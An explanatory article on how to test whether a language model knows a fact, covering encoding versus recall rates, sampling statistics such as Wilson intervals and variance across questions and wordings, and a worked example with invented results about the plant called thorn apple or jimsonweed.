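A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions without the article. The researchers always tested encoding without thinking (the text a model writes for itself before answering), so that the model could not work out the answer. The table gives percentages of all facts for four of the models.

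| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. (The paper gives the range as 25–33 percent in its introduction and 26–34 percent in its results.)

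In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts the models had encoded but did not know directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

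Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them. It encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most visited.

Eight answers per question are enough for averages over thousands of facts, but not for a firm verdict on one. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of the four questions correctly on any attempt. With unlimited attempts it would count as knowing the fact. With eight, it gets at least five right only 59 percent of the time, so it passes all four questions with a probability of

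0.59⁴ ≈ 0.12

The lenient standard has the opposite problem. A model with a 40 percent chance of answering each of the two encoding questions correctly should fail, but in eight attempts at each it will pass at least one of them about 32 percent of the time. Chance can therefore raise the measured rate of encoding and lower that of knowledge. It doesn't explain the leading models' high encoding rates, though, because these stayed nearly as high when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

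### How facts differ from word meanings

These percentages do not apply to words. Each fact in the test links two particular things, and each question has one right answer. A word's meaning consists of many facts, and a model may have learned only some of them.

The encoding test also relies on a passage that states the fact. A tester could adapt this for a word by giving the model the start of its dictionary entry, but the model might complete the entry from memory without being able to use the word. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that a model could not easily guess, whereas a model could guess part of the meaning of "ampicillin" from the name itself.

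The two standards still apply to concepts. A model meets the lenient one if any name or description reliably brings out the knowledge, and the strict one if every ordinary name does so across several questions and wordings.

### What failure after 20 attempts shows

If a model produces a word with probability p on each attempt, the probability that the word is missing from all n attempts is

P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

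With a 10 percent chance per attempt, the word will be missing from all of 20 attempts about 12 percent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A tester can also reverse the calculation to find the highest p that would still leave a 5 percent chance of 20 failures:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a word that never appears in 20 attempts may still have a probability of about 14 percent.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of attempts that a tester needs for a probability P of at least one success:

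n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

If a model has a 10 percent chance of producing the word on each attempt, a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance per attempt is 1 percent, the tester needs 299. This approach comes from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), which applies it to passages that a model has memorized from its training text and shows that checking only the most probable answer can understate what a model can reproduce.

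More attempts, like more substitutes, also make a lucky success more likely. A guess that is right 1 percent of the time will probably succeed at least once in 300 attempts, so a control needs as many attempts as the real word.

### Error bars for small samples

The usual error bar for a success rate r in n attempts is

r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r) / n)

The usual 95 percent error bar is meant to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time, but it works badly for small samples. For one success in 20 it runs from −5 to 15 percent, and for none in 20 it has no width, as if the model were certain never to succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in error bars for a real test with 20 questions. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the error bars contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

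They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results from small samples. The interval runs from about 1 to 24 percent for one success in 20, and from zero to 16 percent for none in 20. That upper limit of 16 percent is slightly above the 14 percent calculated earlier, which was a one-sided limit.

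These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose a tester tries four wordings five times each. If the results for the same wording have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 attempts contain about as much information as

20 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 7

independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual method can fail for small sets of grouped questions even with the standard correction for grouping. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

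### More questions before more repeats

Repeating one question shows how reliably the model answers that question, but not how it would answer others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of variation:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeats of the same question

Suppose two models are each correct on half of all attempts. One has a 50 percent chance on every question, so all its variation is between repeats. The other gets the same half of the questions right every time, so all its variation is between questions, and the tester learns nothing new about it by repeating a question.

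*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these sources of error on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent. Asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of attempts to ask more questions and, once those ran out, to try more wordings.

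A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why. For Q questions in V wordings with R repeats of each combination,

variance of the average = a/Q + b/V + c/(Q · V · R)

Suppose a, b and c, the variances due to questions, wordings and repeats, are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.12. One question in one wording with 20 repeats gives a variance of 0.126, or a standard error of about 0.35. Five questions asked once in each of four wordings also take 20 attempts but give a variance of 0.031, or a standard error of about 0.18. A tester who looked only at the repeats in the first design would report a standard error of 0.08, which is far too small.

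If a model judges the answers, the choice of judge can matter more than the number of repeats. In a safety test with three judge models, Messing found that differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty, while repeats accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

A tester who uses the strict standard needs several wordings of each question, because that standard depends on individual answers, which can change with the wording even when the average doesn't. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers as researchers added up to five paraphrases of a question. Both findings can be true, because changed answers can offset one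 another in the average.

### A complete case

Suppose a test calls the species *Datura stramonium* "thorn apple", and a language model fails a question about it. The tester finds that another name for the species, "jimsonweed", is much more common in the reference corpus. The tester asks the model to name one poison in the plant, and accepts atropine, scopolamine or hyoscyamine. The tester asks each version of the question 20 times, always in the same wording. The results are invented.

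| What the question calls the plant | Correct answers | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual word: "thorn apple" | 1/20 | 1–24% |
| Common synonym: "jimsonweed" | 17/20 | 64–95% |
| Description: white, trumpet-shaped flowers and spiny seed cases | 15/20 | 53–89% |
| Unrelated control: "milkweed", a plant with other poisons | 0/20 | 0–16% |
| Pseudoword: "corvaweed" | 0/20 | 0–16% |

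If the usual word and the synonym worked equally well, a gap this large between them would occur less than once in a million experiments. The difference between 17 and 15 could easily be chance, so the results do not show that the synonym works better than the description.

The controls show that the model does not name these poisons for every plant whose name ends in "weed", and that the question alone does not suggest them. The description doesn't mention poison, so the model must have supplied that fact itself. Its success with the description also makes it less likely that it was only repeating a memorized phrase about jimsonweed.

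The single success with "thorn apple" means little. One success in 20 is statistically indistinguishable from none, so it could be a guess.

The tester can conclude that the model knows which poisons this plant contains but usually fails to use that knowledge when the question says "thorn apple". The model passes the lenient standard because the whole interval for "jimsonweed" is above 50 percent, but it fails the strict one because the whole interval for "thorn apple" is below 50 percent. The verdict covers one fact in one wording, so it does not yet show that the model knows the plant more generally.

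Three explanations for the failure remain. The model may never have learned the name "thorn apple". It may have linked the name to something else, such as apples or hawthorn, which people also call thornapple. Or it may know that the name means jimsonweed but not use that knowledge when answering the question. The output layer can't be the reason, because the model didn't have to produce "thorn apple", which was already in the question, and it could name the poisons when the question said "jimsonweed" instead.

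The best next test is to ask the model what a thorn apple is, in four wordings with five attempts each. If it describes hawthorn or a kind of apple, it has linked the name to the wrong thing. If it describes jimsonweed, it has linked the name to the right plant but didn't use that link. If it says it doesn't know or gives a different answer each time, it has probably not learned the name. The tester should also use the name "jimsonweed" to ask where the plant grows and what its seeds look like, to find out whether the model knows more about the plant than its poisons.

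Repeating the original question more times would be a poor use of samples. With 200 attempts, the tester might learn that the success rate for "thorn apple" is 4 percent rather than 8, but could not rule out any of the three explanations.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the tester has used enough attempts to rule out chance.

| Result | Justified conclusion | What remains open |
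|---|---|---|
| The usual word works on several questions and wordings, and invented names with the same clues fail. | The model knows the concept and links the word to it. | Whether it knows facts that the tester did not ask about. |
| The usual word fails, a true synonym works, and the controls fail. | The model knows the concept, and the usual word is the obstacle. | Whether the link is missing, wrong or unused. |
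| Every name fails, but a description that leaves out the answer works. | The model can connect the description with the tested fact. | Whether it knows the concept by a name that the tester did not try. |
| The model can explain the word but does not produce it from its meaning. | It has the link from word to meaning. | Whether the reverse link is missing or only weak. |
| A first letter brings out the right word much more often than it brings out decoys. | The model connects the definition with that word. | Whether it retrieved the word or searched for one that fits. |
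| The model only picks the word out of a list. | It can tell the word from those particular alternatives. | Whether it eliminated the others without knowing the word. |
| The model uses the word in sentences but can't define it or answer questions about it. | It can copy or place the word. | Whether it knows the concept by another name. |
| A probe succeeds on new cases where word counts fail, but every prompt fails. | The model's internal activity contains relevant information. | Whether the model can use that information. |
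| The controls succeed as often as the real names. | The test says nothing about the concept. | Everything, until the tester changes the questions. |
| All names, descriptions and hints fail, but the same tests work for a similar concept that the model knows. | The model probably lacks the concept or knows very little about it. | Whether an untried name or setting would work. |
| The tests also fail for a concept that the model certainly knows. | The test is faulty. | Everything, until the tester repairs it. |

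### Does success with help count as knowing?

Several of these rows describe a model that succeeds only with help, and researchers disagree about whether that is knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge and applies several of them to one example, in which Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs.

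If knowledge requires a true belief that is consistent with the model's other beliefs, Llama did not know that platypuses are mammals, because its answers about eggs imply that they aren't. It did know if a true belief with a good justification is enough, because it gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knew under a more practical definition, which requires only that the belief usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

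Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54 percent said that language models don't know things now and 11 percent said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. Those answers concern the models of 2024, but the groups' different standards for knowledge may last longer. About half of the computer scientists agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the philosophers disagreed.

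Hints are difficult to classify because they supply part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) corrected many wrong answers by giving models the first token of the right answer, but they acknowledge that this alone does not show that a model had stored the fact.

The case for counting success with thinking is stronger, because nobody gives the model any part of the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) asked three models simple factual questions up to 100 times each, with thinking on and off. Thinking brought out answers that the models almost never reached without it.

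Some of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. The filler contained no information, so the extra correct answers must have come from what the model had already learned.

Related facts helped more than filler. With thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the right one when the researchers supplied a list of the kings before him, taken from the model's own earlier thinking. This looks more like remembering than reasoning, since the first nine names do not logically imply the tenth.

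But thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the same set of questions, Gemini's answers were right 41.4 percent of the time when every fact it recalled while thinking was correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. The gap was smaller but remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Whether thinking helps also depends on the model and the prompt. In Calderon and colleagues' study, asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts unless prompted or trained to. A model that fails with thinking turned on may therefore still have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it.

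Internal access is the most disputed case. Under the ranking measure in *Inside-Out*, a model can count as knowing an answer that it never writes. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right prompt would bring out. If no prompt ever does, there is little reason to call it knowledge under the practical definition, because it never leads to a correct answer.

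The standard should depend on what the tester needs to decide. Someone who relies on a model's plain answers about poisonous plants needs the strict standard, because a warning that appears only when the prompt uses the word "jimsonweed" will not help a person who asks about thorn apples. A developer deciding how to improve the model also needs the lenient standard. The model needs more training data or capacity if the knowledge is missing, but if the knowledge is stored and hard to reach, teaching the model to use it may be enough.
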